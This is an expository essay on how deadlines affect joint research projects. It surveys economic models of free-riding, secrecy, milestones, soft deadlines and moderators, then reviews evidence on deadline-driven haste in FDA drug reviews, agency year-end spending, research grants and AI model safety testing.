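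The two papers differ on what has to be added for a deadline to help. Bonatti and Hörner assume that success is public but that the partners don't know whether the project can succeed. Partners who wait for each other learn this too slowly, and a deadline makes them learn faster. Campbell and colleagues assume the partners already know the project is feasible, so the deadline helps for a different reason, which is that a partner who succeeds can conceal the success.

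Bonatti and Hörner's results therefore give a reason not to watch how hard partners work, while Campbell and colleagues' results give a reason not to make partners report what they have found. Requiring partners to announce every success at once would take the two laboratories from 0.74 back to 0.50 at best. Partners with a well-chosen deadline would therefore vote against such a rule, and would not want to promise each other openness either.

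A badly chosen deadline can reverse that advice. Suppose the second success is worth only 0.2, too little to be worth pursuing even for the two laboratories together, and the deadline is six months. Both laboratories then work at full effort whether or not they see each other's successes. Hiding successes only delays the method, and each laboratory gets 0.44 with secrecy and 0.46 without it.

Neither model covers a project that may not be feasible and whose successes are easy to hide, which is probably the most common kind. The two effects could oppose each other in such a project. Partners who hear nothing cannot tell failure from a hidden success, so they learn less about whether the project is feasible. An announcement would prove that it is, so a successful partner might make one to encourage the other, if a second success were still worth the work.

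### What the result depends on

In this model, the incentive to hide a success depends mainly on diminishing returns. A partner hides a success because news of it would make the other stop searching. If a second success were worth as much as the first, the news would not discourage the other partner, and if it were worth more, a successful partner would want to share the news.

At the other extreme, a second success may add almost nothing. If it is worth less than 0.05 in the example, a successful laboratory announces its result at once, because even a year of its partner's full effort would not make up for a year's delay. The deadline then brings no gain. Between these extremes, the payoff under the best deadline rises with the value of the second success, from 0.58 at a value of 0.2 to 0.65 at 0.3 and 0.74 at 0.4. A deadline of this kind therefore suits problems on which two independent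 findings are clearly better than one, but does little for a search that ends with a single complete answer.

*Time to Decide* has an example in which the rate of decline follows from the problem itself. Two people have to estimate an unknown quantity, and their loss is the square of their error. Each can pay for a noisy measurement. If a measurement carries as much information as they started with, the first removes half of the expected loss and the second removes a sixth, so the second is worth a third as much. If each measurement carries four times that much information, the second is worth only a ninth as much as the first, so partners with very good instruments have less reason to stay silent.

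Secrecy can make partners produce too much, even though each would like to leave the work to the other. If the second success is worth 0.26, the pair would do best to stop at the first. But under the best deadline, they end up on average with a method worth slightly more than a single success.

Campbell and colleagues solve the model fully only for partners who would each put in the effort for one success, but they also look at partners who would do so for two. With a short deadline, these partners work as hard as they can and reveal nothing, while with no deadline they work little and reveal everything. Campbell and colleagues expect a similar pattern for deadlines in between but have not proved it.

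Partners also conceal a success only if it will still count when the decision is made. Campbell and colleagues examine this condition in a 2012 version of the paper. If whoever uses the project can draw only on results the partners have already shared, a successful partner shares at once so that its result is not wasted. The partners then behave as if successes were public, and their best payoff falls to the lower level they would get in that case. A funder who refuses to count late disclosures would therefore get openness but less effort, and AI developers sharing safety findings under such a rule would face the same tradeoff.

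Paying for successes has the opposite effect. In the 2012 version, a bonus for every partner who brings a success to the final decision lengthens both the period of full effort and the period of silence. In the example, a bonus of 0.02 raises X from 1.79 to 2.01 years and Y from 6.67 to 6.93.

Each unit of effort also costs the partners in this model the same amount. In a related setting, whether secrecy helps depends on how the cost of extra effort changes. *Outcome Disclosure and Temporal Refinement in Multi-Battle Team Contests* (2026) compares contests in which players learn the results of earlier battles with contests in which they do not. Disclosure makes players try harder when the next battle is likely to matter and less hard when it is not, but their average incentive stays the same. Hiding the results does at least as well as disclosing them if each further unit of output costs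 more than the last, and disclosure does at least as well if each costs less. The comparison with partners is loose, because these teams are rivals and nobody gains by concealing a win.

The most questionable assumption is that the two laboratories behave alike. Campbell and colleagues show that their equilibrium is essentially the only symmetric one, setting aside cases in which both partners expect to stop on some earlier day regardless of what they have found, which amounts to setting their own deadline. But without a deadline, there is also an equilibrium in which one laboratory works at full effort and uses the method as soon as it succeeds, while the other does nothing. The idle laboratory sees no reason to help because the method will arrive in a year on average anyway, and the busy one keeps working because it knows that nobody else will.

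Campbell and colleagues point out that this arrangement is worse than slow work by both laboratories if one laboratory's full capacity is less than the two would supply together while waiting for each other. In the example, one laboratory's full capacity is five times that combined amount. The busy laboratory gets 0.45 and the idle one 0.95, an average of 0.70. That is nearly as good as the 0.74 from the best deadline, and the method arrives nine months sooner.

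Each laboratory would rather be the idle one, which makes it hard to agree on who does the work. If they could agree, and the idle laboratory paid the other 0.25, both would have 0.70 without a deadline or secrecy. The case for a deadline is therefore strongest when the partners are equals who cannot settle who should go first.

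## The case for adding milestones, flexible dates or a go-between

The deadlines described so far fall on the same day whatever the partners have achieved. Several economists consider such a date crude because it ends a nearly finished project just as it ends one that has made no progress, and it gives a successful partner no reason to report the success early. They would combine the date with checks, reports, payments or an intermediary, and sometimes replace it altogether. Their proposals can work better than a fixed date alone, but they require more information and more power to enforce the rules.

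### Checking progress less often

Some joint projects advance steadily and do not depend on a breakthrough. Suppose two laboratories are building a database that is useless until complete, and both can see how much of it is done. The harder a laboratory works at any moment, the more burdensome each extra hour becomes. Georgiadis (2017), in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods*, models projects of this kind and finds that the partners work too slowly, as in the other models, and also do too much of their work early.

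They work early to spur each other on. When one laboratory adds entries today, the finished database comes closer, and the other laboratory then works harder to reach it. In the team optimum, effort grows over time at the discount rate r, because costs that come later weigh less. With n partners who can see the progress, effort grows only at the rate

r × n/(2n − 1)

which is two thirds of r for two partners and little more than half of r for a large group.

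Suppose the database is worth 1 to each laboratory, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and the team optimum would finish the work in five years. Left to themselves, the laboratories take nine years, and each gets a payoff of 0.298 instead of 0.368. A five-year deadline makes them finish on time. They still start about 9 per cent too fast and end about 7 per cent too slow, but this costs them very little. Their payoff is 0.367, so the deadline alone closes 99 per cent of the gap. (A larger prize would not make them work any harder once the deadline binds, since they already do just enough to meet it.)

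Georgiadis removes the remaining loss by hiding all progress until the deadline. A laboratory then can't influence its partner by working early, so it spreads its work as the team would want. This restores the team optimum, although the improvement in the example is tiny.

Infrequent checks are more useful when the partners cannot commit to a deadline. If the database is unfinished after five years, both laboratories will want to extend the date. Georgiadis suggests that they agree to check progress at year five and then not again for a long time. Nobody benefits until a check confirms that the database is complete, so a laboratory that leaves some entries undone has to wait for the next check. If that check came at year six, a laboratory could raise its payoff from 0.37 to 0.43 by secretly falling short and then sharing the leftover work with its partner. The second check must come no earlier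 than about year nine to remove this incentive. The laboratories then finish by year five voluntarily. They still need some commitment, because if they found work missing at year five, both would want to check again within months.

A badly timed progress check does harm. Suppose the five-year deadline is firm and the laboratories hold one progress meeting halfway. A laboratory that skips work before the meeting will have to do only half of it afterwards, because its partner will do the other half. Both therefore hold back before the meeting and double their effort afterwards. They complete only 28 per cent of the database by then, compared with 44 per cent in the team optimum, and the payoff falls to 0.344, which is lower than if they could watch the progress all the time.

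Hiding progress also requires each laboratory to trust the other to work. Neither would build the whole database alone in five years, so if each expects the other to do nothing, neither starts. Georgiadis assumes that progress is predictable and that the partners know each other's abilities, so checking progress can never reveal anything useful. In a project with surprises, the partners would lose useful information by not checking.

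### Milestones and self-reported progress

A funder can also tie money to intermediate results. In *Collaborative Work Dynamics in Projects with Co-Production*, Rahmani, Roels and Karmarkar compare how deadlines and targets motivate effort. They consider a client and a vendor who develop something together, such as software, where the client may stop the project whenever it is good enough. If the client can verify the vendor's effort, both should work hard either when the deadline is close and little has been produced, or when the project is close to the client's target.

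If the client cannot verify effort and pays a fee for each period plus a fixed bonus at the end, the vendor still pushes near the target but not near the deadline. It receives the bonus when the project ends, even if the deadline ends it before the target is reached. Projects that start well therefore finish early, while slow ones continue until the deadline. This result depends on the form of payment, which is common.

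A milestone can also show whether a project is worth continuing. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives the example of venture capitalists who pay for a prototype first, so that they can learn about the project's quality at a lower cost and still be free to stop.

This is straightforward if the funder can verify the intermediate result. Often only the researchers know whether they have made progress, and they may not be honest about it. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a survey of software practitioners in which 86 per cent had come across false reports. They ask how a funder can still use self-reported progress.

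In their model, a funder pays one researcher for a project that needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. Both know the project is feasible, but only the researcher sees the first breakthrough, and the researcher can secretly divert the money. Suppose each breakthrough takes a year of honest work on average, funding costs 1 a year, and diverting it is worth 0.5 a year to the researcher. The finished project is worth 5 to the funder.

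A single final date works badly here. A researcher who has made neither breakthrough with a month to go has a 0.3 per cent chance of making both in time. Unless the reward for success is enormous, the researcher does better by giving up and diverting the last month's money. If the funder dismissed anyone who reported no progress shortly before the end, everyone would report progress. The funder could get honest reports by paying a researcher who admits to having made no progress as much as they would have gained by diverting the money, but the researcher would still stop working.

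Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. In the example, the funder guarantees the money for 17 months and then asks whether the researcher has made the first breakthrough. If so, the researcher gets a further 19 months to finish, with a hard deadline. If not, probation begins, and the funder may cancel the project at any moment. The risk of cancellation is constant and would end the project after 19 months on average. A researcher who reports the breakthrough during probation also gets a further 19 months to finish.

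The length of the final stretch comes from a formula. If x is that length divided by the average time per stage, v the value of the finished project and k the expected cost of funding one stage, then

(x + 2)e^(−x) = (v − 2k)/(v − k)

The right-hand side is 3/4 in the example, which gives x = 1.56, or 19 months.

Researchers have no reason to lie under this scheme. A researcher who falsely claims a breakthrough can divert money for 19 months, which is worth 0.78. Working honestly on probation is also worth 0.78, because it may still lead to the reward. A researcher who has made the breakthrough prefers 19 secure months to the risk of cancellation.

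The funder's expected gain is 0.81, compared with 0.76 under the best scheme that uses fixed dates and pays researchers for admitting failure. The project is slightly less likely to succeed, at 80 per cent compared with 82, but the funder does better because it has to promise the researcher less. The funder's advantage shrinks for more valuable projects, and at a value of 10 it is below 1 per cent.

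A soft deadline therefore works better than a hard one when the work has several stages and the funder cannot verify the early ones. If there is only one stage, a hard date is best. If the funder can verify the first breakthrough, it can set a hard date for each stage. Green and Taylor also find that requiring a little paperwork helps if the funder asks for it only at the soft deadline, because anyone who wants to lie must then file the report, but a researcher who finishes earlier need not. Putting the somewhat harder stage first also helps.

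A funder can put random cancellation into practice by secretly drawing the date when probation begins. Green and Taylor point out that the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation threaten to cut funding for grantees who report late, without saying exactly when or by how much, which resembles a soft deadline more than a hard one.

Sticking to such a plan is harder than making it. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that can suffer setbacks. After a late setback, the sponsor decides at random whether to cancel or extend the project, so it may run far over schedule and still be cancelled. A sponsor who cannot commit to a random decision grants more time.

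### Dates that depend on what researchers know

The right date also depends on how able the researchers are. Suppose a result is worth 1, a year of work costs 0.5, and the researchers initially put the probability that the project is feasible at 0.8. A researcher who would need 16 months on average to succeed at a feasible project should give up after 11 months. One who would need 12 months should give up after 17, and one who would need only three should give up after 10. Greater ability makes each month of work more valuable, but also makes each month of failure stronger evidence against the project.

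Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, consider a funder who knows neither the researcher's ability nor how hard the researcher works. The funder offers two contracts with different end dates and lets the researcher choose. The contract for a more able researcher runs for the efficient time, but the one for a less able researcher usually ends too soon. Ending it early makes it less attractive to an able researcher, who could otherwise profit by taking it. If the funder could observe either effort or ability, both contracts would run for the efficient time.

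Payment also depends on when the researcher succeeds. The less able researcher's bonus rises until the contract ends, to make up for growing doubts about the project. The funder can get the same result by paying in advance and charging a penalty for each period without success, much as publishers pay authors an advance and may ask for it back if no book appears. If a larger share of researchers are able, the funder may shorten the contract for less able researchers so much that the average chance of success falls.

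In Madsen (2022), *Designing Deadlines*, a firm relies on an expert who knows more than it does about how much work the project still needs, and who wants to stay employed. The best contract sets a deadline and offers payments that shrink as the deadline approaches, so the expert loses money by delaying. If the firm can also learn from the project's output, the deadline starts out hard and softens as performance declines.

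These results, like Green and Taylor's, concern one researcher or expert and one funder. There is no partner to leave the work to, so the dates in these models do not address free-riding. With partners, too, a date can depend on their reports or abilities only if they gain by being honest. Partners may also hear each other's reports. News of a milestone raises their belief in the project, as in Moroni's model with several workers and several milestones, and this encourages them to work. But the news may also suggest that the others can finish without help. Probation for a whole team would also threaten partners who had done their part.

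### A reward that shrinks with time

Campbell and colleagues' own remedies do apply to partners. They return to the two laboratories that know their method exists and can hide a success until the deadline. A bonus for successes makes those laboratories work harder but also stay silent for longer. Campbell and colleagues therefore suggest a reward that shrinks until the method goes into use. (A payment that depends on who reveals a success first could have the same effect.)

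Without a deadline, each laboratory works at the rate δ/c, where δ is the yearly cost of delay and c the cost of a year's full effort. To get full effort, the total cost of delay has to equal the cost of working at full capacity. If m is the maximum effort, the reward should therefore shrink each year by

c × m − δ

In the example this is 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.45 a year for each laboratory. Both then work at full capacity. A laboratory that succeeds reports its success at once, because by staying silent for a year it would lose 0.5 and gain at most 0.4, the value of a second success.

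The first success comes after six months on average, compared with five years without the scheme. Not counting the money that changes hands, each laboratory's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.725. The best deadline with secrecy gave a slightly higher payoff, 0.74, because it often produced a second success, but the method went into use only after 21 months. The shrinking reward better suits a funder who wants one good method quickly.

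The rate does not have to be exact. If the reward shrank by only 0.2 a year, the laboratories would work at half capacity and still get 0.70. Too fast a rate is more dangerous, because the laboratories might declare an unfinished method ready to stop the losses. To rule this out, Campbell and colleagues require the first success to be worth more than twice what it costs to produce. The example is exactly on the border of this condition, since a laboratory working alone would expect 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The funder also needs enough money to start with a large reward, or the power to fine the laboratories once the reward has run out.

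### A go-between who hears successes in confidence

Campbell and colleagues' second remedy is to add a moderator, which keeps the benefits of secrecy but avoids some of the waiting. Under the best deadline, both laboratories have often finished while each is still waiting for the other. With a moderator, each laboratory reports its success to the moderator, who tells nobody and puts the method to use once both have succeeded or the deadline arrives.

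With the deadline at 1.79 years, the moderator brings the method into use seven months earlier on average, and each laboratory's payoff rises from 0.74 to 0.77. A laboratory that has not yet succeeded also has more reason to work, since its success may end the project early.

The laboratories would do even better without the deadline. If the moderator is committed to waiting until both succeed, neither laboratory can leave the work to the other. Both therefore work at full capacity, the method goes into use after 18 months on average, and each laboratory gets 0.825, close to the team optimum of 0.85. With such a moderator, a deadline can even weaken effort, because it gives a laboratory another way to end the project besides succeeding.

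This requires the laboratories to give up the right to use the method on their own. After a long silence, an unsuccessful laboratory would be nearly sure that its partner had succeeded. Using the method at once would then be worth 1 to it. Continuing to work toward a second success would add 0.4 but subtract an expected 0.55 through work and delay, so the laboratory would end the project if it could.

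The moderator's motives also matter, because one who cares about the laboratories' total payoff can be of no use to them. Suppose a second success is worth only 0.2 to each laboratory. It would bring the pair 0.4 but take 0.5 of work, so this moderator would put the method to use as soon as one laboratory reported a success. But that laboratory would rather have its partner keep working, since it gains 0.2 from a year of the partner's effort and loses only 0.05 from the delay. It therefore doesn't report its success, because it knows what the moderator would do.

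A moderator who does none of the work, but gains from the method and loses from delay, has the same incentives as the successful laboratory. Both prefer to wait, so the laboratory can safely report its success to the moderator. A future user of the method may therefore be a better go-between than a public-spirited official, unless the official can make a binding promise to wait.

### Choosing between rival approaches

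Partners may also disagree about which approach to pursue. Deb, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski (2025), in *Fostering collaboration*, study an organisation that must choose one of two projects by a fixed date, when each project belongs to a team that wants its own to be chosen. Each team can work on its own project or help with the other, and everyone can see how both are doing. The paper's example is Telstar Communications, where two teams of 50 people developed rival software platforms until the company chose one and had both teams work on it.

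If the organisation waits until the date and then picks the better project, each team works only on its own project, and half the work goes into one that nobody will use. If it chooses at the start, both teams work together, but perhaps on the wrong project.

Which mistake is worse depends on the time available. Deb and colleagues measure value so that a project, on average, gains 1 per unit of time when both teams work on it, stays level with one team, and loses 1 with neither. Random variation has a standard deviation of 1 over one unit of time. If two projects start with equal value and T units of time remain, choosing at once is worth T, while competing until the end is worth about 0.56 × √T. Choosing at once is therefore clearly better with one unit left (1 compared with 0.56), but competing is better with a tenth of a unit left (0.18 compared with 0.10).

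The best rule has the teams compete first and then collaborate. The organisation announces in advance how large a lead a project needs to win, and lowers this threshold to zero as the date approaches. It chooses the first project to reach the threshold, and both teams then work on that one. Competition comes first because the organisation can learn from it which project to back. If the teams collaborated first, they might spend their joint effort on a project that the organisation later dropped.

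Under this rule, the organisation always makes its choice before the final date. The choice is irreversible, so the organisation must keep to it even if the chosen project later falls behind the other. Deb and colleagues show that rival teams can also collaborate without a final choice, since under some rules they switch back and forth between competing and helping each other. But while the teams collaborate, the organisation cannot let new developments affect its choice, which is why the best rule leaves collaboration until last. Effort is no burden to the teams in this model, so they have no reason to free-ride. The rule gets partners who already work hard on rival solutions to collaborate, but it would not make idle partners work.

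### What the date-setter has to observe and enforce

| Arrangement | What the date-setter must observe | What the date-setter must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Plain deadline | The date | An end to the work, or a decision, on that day |
| Infrequent checks | Total progress on the check dates | No benefits and no other checks in between |
| Verified milestones | Each intermediate result | An end to funding after a missed milestone |
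| Soft deadline | Final success and the researcher's reports | Random cancellation, and rewards that depend on the date of success |
| Dates chosen by ability | Final success and its date | Separate contracts, with fees, bonuses or penalties |
| Shrinking reward | When the method goes into use | Falling payments, and possibly fines |
| Go-between | Each partner's successes, in confidence | Secrecy, and control over when the method goes into use |
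| Early choice between approaches | The state of both projects throughout | A choice that nobody can reopen |

The main argument for a plain deadline, shown in the first row, is that a funder can run one without judging progress, trusting reports or paying for results. Choosing a good date takes some knowledge of the project, though how much varies by case. For the laboratories that hide their successes, any date in a wide range is better than no deadline. For the database, the deadline alone achieves nearly everything that hidden progress could add. Zhang also found that a hard, early date can keep a developer from idling at the start of a doubtful project.

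Even the best simple deadline gains partners very little when they see every success but do not know whether the project is feasible. Better instruments would be worth most here, but the remedies for partners proposed by Georgiadis and by Campbell and colleagues assume that the project can succeed. A funder would have to adapt them or use a contract like Wu's, which requires the funder to know who made the discovery.

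## The case that deadlines trade quality and safety for speed

A laboratory can meet a deadline by taking less care. The models described so far leave this out. In them, a laboratory either has a working method or does not, everyone can tell which, and a deadline affects only how hard the laboratory works and when it reports. Studies of drug regulators, government buyers and academic scientists show clearly that deadlines affect when people finish, and less clearly that the results are worse.

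Suppose one of the two laboratories has a method that seems to work, but with a 20 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would cost its users 300. A two-month check would find the fault. Skipping the check costs the users an expected 60. The laboratory bears only a tenth of that, or 6, because faults come to light years later and are hard to trace. Each month of delay costs the laboratory 1, so it runs the check, which costs it 2 and saves it 6. Now suppose the check would run past a deadline, and missing the deadline costs the laboratory another 5. The check would then cost the laboratory 7 and still save it only 6, so the laboratory skips the check and delivers on time.

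Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe this mechanism in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a study of US drug reviews. Anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the punishment is quick and certain. The consequences of a poor decision are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear, if they appear at all. Deadlines are less dangerous when inspectors can examine the product, as in construction.

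Partners have one more reason to skip the check, since each can leave it to the other. If they can't see each other's effort, neither can be sure the other has checked anything.

Skipping the check is sometimes the better choice, because users also lose by waiting. If they lose 10 for each month without the method, they lose 20 during the two-month check, but the check saves them 60. If they lose more than 30 a month, they are better off with the unchecked method. Much of the disagreement about real deadlines is about how much users lose by waiting, which few studies can measure.

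### Drug reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs may be sold in the United States. For two decades before 1992, it had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge companies fees and in return expected it to review nine in ten drugs on time. The limit was 12 months for standard drugs, cut to 10 in 1997, and six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment. If the agency missed this target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

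The limits affected when the FDA made its decisions. Carpenter and colleagues examined 1,034 drugs the agency approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, it was about eight times as likely to approve a pending priority drug in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the limit, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. When the limit for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals in the tenth month also rose.

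It is harder to tell whether the hurried approvals were worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported in 2008 that they were. In their data, 14 per cent of drugs approved close to the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's records had errors too. His corrected figures, in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline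 and 5 per cent of 226 others. Since 88 of 314 drugs is far from a vast majority, the two sides were probably counting different things.

These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few corrections can change the result noticeably.

The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and controlled for more factors, including the disease, the drug's priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

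The main rival explanation is that troublesome drugs take longer to review, so they are still waiting when the deadline comes. If that were the only cause, the drugs approved after the deadline should have the most problems, and the study counts those drugs in the comparison group. But late drugs may have had extra testing, so this argument does not rule out the rival explanation.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that FDA reviewers save time on the last steps of a review, which often include consulting outside experts and settling the wording of the drug's label. In a 2003 government survey, staff complained of too little time for debate and a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under a time limit were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. There is weaker evidence that drugs approved just before the deadline were less likely than others to go before a committee, since the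 difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

The economists Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli later reanalysed the 2012 data. Nardinelli had answered the original study for the FDA. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they say that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. Once they had dealt with both, the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

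Nardinelli also worked with Schick, Miller and colleagues on *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), which questions whether more time would help at all. They found that most of the easily quantified information in a review did not predict later problems, though priority drugs and drugs approved with a boxed warning had more of them. They concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen the problems. But such information would not show whether a discussion of a label's wording was hurried, so their test could miss the kind of haste that Carpenter and colleagues have in mind.

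Another team's data also show the link. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports on work by Nicholas Downing and others covering 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median of nearly twelve years, 32 per cent of the drugs had a safety event, and the rate was higher among those approved near the deadline. This study used a broader measure, which included FDA safety announcements as well as warnings and withdrawals. Carpenter's data errors therefore cannot account for all of the evidence. But the drugs approved near a deadline were not chosen at random in this study either. Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so estimates about withdrawals rest on very few cases.

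### Rushing when no rule requires it

Regulators also hurry to approve drugs before dates they face no penalty for missing. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020), Cohen, Gurun and Li examined 3,312 drug approvals from the United States and 4,871 from Europe and Asia, going back to 1980. December accounted for 15 per cent of approvals in the United States and 21 per cent in Europe and Asia, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States only, and before Lunar New Year in Asian countries only.

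None of these regulators had an official target for the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, but that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers simply like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than drugs approved for the same disease in other months of the same year. The gap was larger in years when a bigger share of approvals fell in December, which is consistent with heavier workloads leading to more haste. With full controls, the US estimate is only borderline significant, while the European one is stronger. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug, but adjusting the US figures for market size made little difference.

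Cohen and colleagues tested two other explanations. Regulators might save their hardest cases for the end of the year, but drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. Companies might also time their weakest applications to be due in December, hoping for an easy review. Cohen and colleagues calculated when each US drug was due for approval under the FDA's time limit, and found that drugs due in December were no more harmful than the rest.

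That last result also counts slightly against the rushing explanation. Drugs due in December are presumably more likely than others to be approved in December, so they should show at least a little of the extra harm if haste makes drugs less safe. The test may have been too weak to find it, or December approvals may differ in some unmeasured way.

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies. Regulators could cap the number of drugs they approve in a month, for example at twice the average of the previous eleven months. Or they could review December's approvals again in January, before the drugs can be sold. The second remedy would also suit a joint research project. The partners would submit their method by the deadline, and someone would check it afterwards, when finishing quickly no longer brought any reward.

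US government agencies, which usually lose any money they have not spent by the end of the fiscal year, show a similar pattern. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017), whom Cohen and colleagues cite, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week before it. Information technology projects bought in that week also received markedly lower quality ratings.

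A fall in quality at the end of the year does not prove carelessness, because agencies might sensibly keep money in reserve for emergencies and buy the least urgent things last. But the Department of Justice, which could carry unspent technology money into the next year, had only a small year-end rise in such spending. This suggests that the expiry date causes much of the rush, although the evidence comes from a single department. A funder whose money for joint research lapses on a fixed date could expect something similar, and its partners would find it much easier to show that they had spent the money than that they had spent it well.

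### What waiting costs

Defenders of deadlines point out that patients also suffer when a good drug arrives late. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research organisation, makes this argument about strict approval standards in general, and adds that companies facing them develop fewer new drugs. FDA reviews did become much faster after 1992, with the average time falling from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines don't explain all of this change, because the fees that came with them also paid for more reviewers.

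Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Their study could not settle this because it compares drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at other times under the same system. It does not measure how many patients lived longer because the whole system sped up, and it leaves out drugs that the FDA turned down.

Cohen and colleagues also estimate how many deaths rushed December approvals cause. Their lowest estimate is roughly 1,400 a year. US and European regulators approve 77 drugs in an average December. Each has about 240 more reported adverse effects than it would have had if approved at another time, and about 7.6 per cent of such reports involve a death. Other assumptions raise the estimate to 9,000 deaths a year.

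The lower figure works out to about 18 deaths per December drug, so haste would save lives overall if getting the average drug to patients sooner prevented more than 18 deaths. Cohen and colleagues cannot say whether it does, because they have no data on the patients the drugs helped. They note that even if regulators are too cautious, there is no good reason to be less cautious only in December.

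A regulator may also be able to save time without a tighter deadline. In *An FDA Report Card*, DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok compared 12 of the FDA's review divisions, using nearly 200 products launched between 2004 and 2012, and found wide differences in their performance. All the divisions had the same official time limits, so the differences must have come from something else, such as the difficulty of the drugs or the way each division worked.

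### Grants that allow for failure

A deadline can affect which project a researcher chooses as well as how carefully they carry it out. Suppose an ambitious project takes four years on average to succeed, with success equally likely at any moment. A researcher with a three-year grant has a 47 per cent chance of running out of time before the project succeeds. With a five-year grant, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If failure means closing the laboratory, the researcher may well prefer a safer project under the shorter grant.

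Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested this idea by comparing two ways of funding American life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually gave grants of three to five years for a particular project and rarely renewed them after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, appointed scientists for five years and usually renewed them at least once. They could change projects when they liked, their first review was lenient, and anyone HHMI dropped still got two years of reduced funding.

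The sample included 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a blog. Azoulay and colleagues followed their work until 2006 and compared it with that of NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They adjusted for differences between the groups that existed before the HHMI appointments.

HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the prize winners, and 96 per cent more papers that ranked in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Taking bigger risks would produce more of both successes and failures, whereas it is hard to explain the rise in both if HHMI merely picked people on their way up. The topics of their papers also changed more.

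Still, it is unclear how much of this came from having more time. HHMI also offered prestige, freedom to change direction and better feedback, and its support may have left the scientists with more money. Azoulay and colleagues try to separate some of these influences but cannot isolate the effect of the grant's length. HHMI's scientists also faced a review, so the study compares a distant, lenient review with an earlier, stricter one.

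Later evidence suggests that extra time alone has little effect. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham asked a representative sample of US academics how they would respond to imaginary grants of different lengths and sizes. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Longer and larger grants both reduced researchers' emphasis on speed. These effects were all small, and the researchers would give up very little money for more time. People may respond differently to real grants, but these answers make it less likely that length alone explains HHMI's results.

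The theory behind HHMI's approach conflicts with the case for early deadlines. Zhang's firm does better by promising to stop a project early. Manso, who co-wrote the HHMI study, showed in a separate model that a funder may do better by promising to continue after early failure, even if stopping looks sensible, because this encourages the researcher to try something new. Zhang's developer chooses between working and idling, while Manso's researcher chooses mainly between a familiar approach and an untested one. A funder of joint research may face both problems, in which case a deadline early enough to stop partners waiting for each other could also push them toward safe projects.

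The geneticist Mario Capecchi took a risk despite such a deadline. In 1980 he applied to the NIH for a grant covering three projects, and the reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. He later wrote that the NIH would have cut off his funding if he had failed to get strong results in time. He got them within four years, and the work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 2007. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that few scientists in his position would take the same risk.

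### AI releases

AI companies set launch dates for new models and test the models for dangerous behaviour beforehand. If development takes longer than planned, testing is an obvious place to save time. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, down from months. The company said automated tests had made the work faster.

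That explanation is plausible, since an automated test can take less time without being worse. The two newspapers described how long the testing took, relying largely on accounts from people involved. Neither could compare the faults in hurried models with those in others, as researchers have tried to do for drugs. The reports are therefore good evidence that launch dates put pressure on testing, but they don't show how many problems the testers missed.

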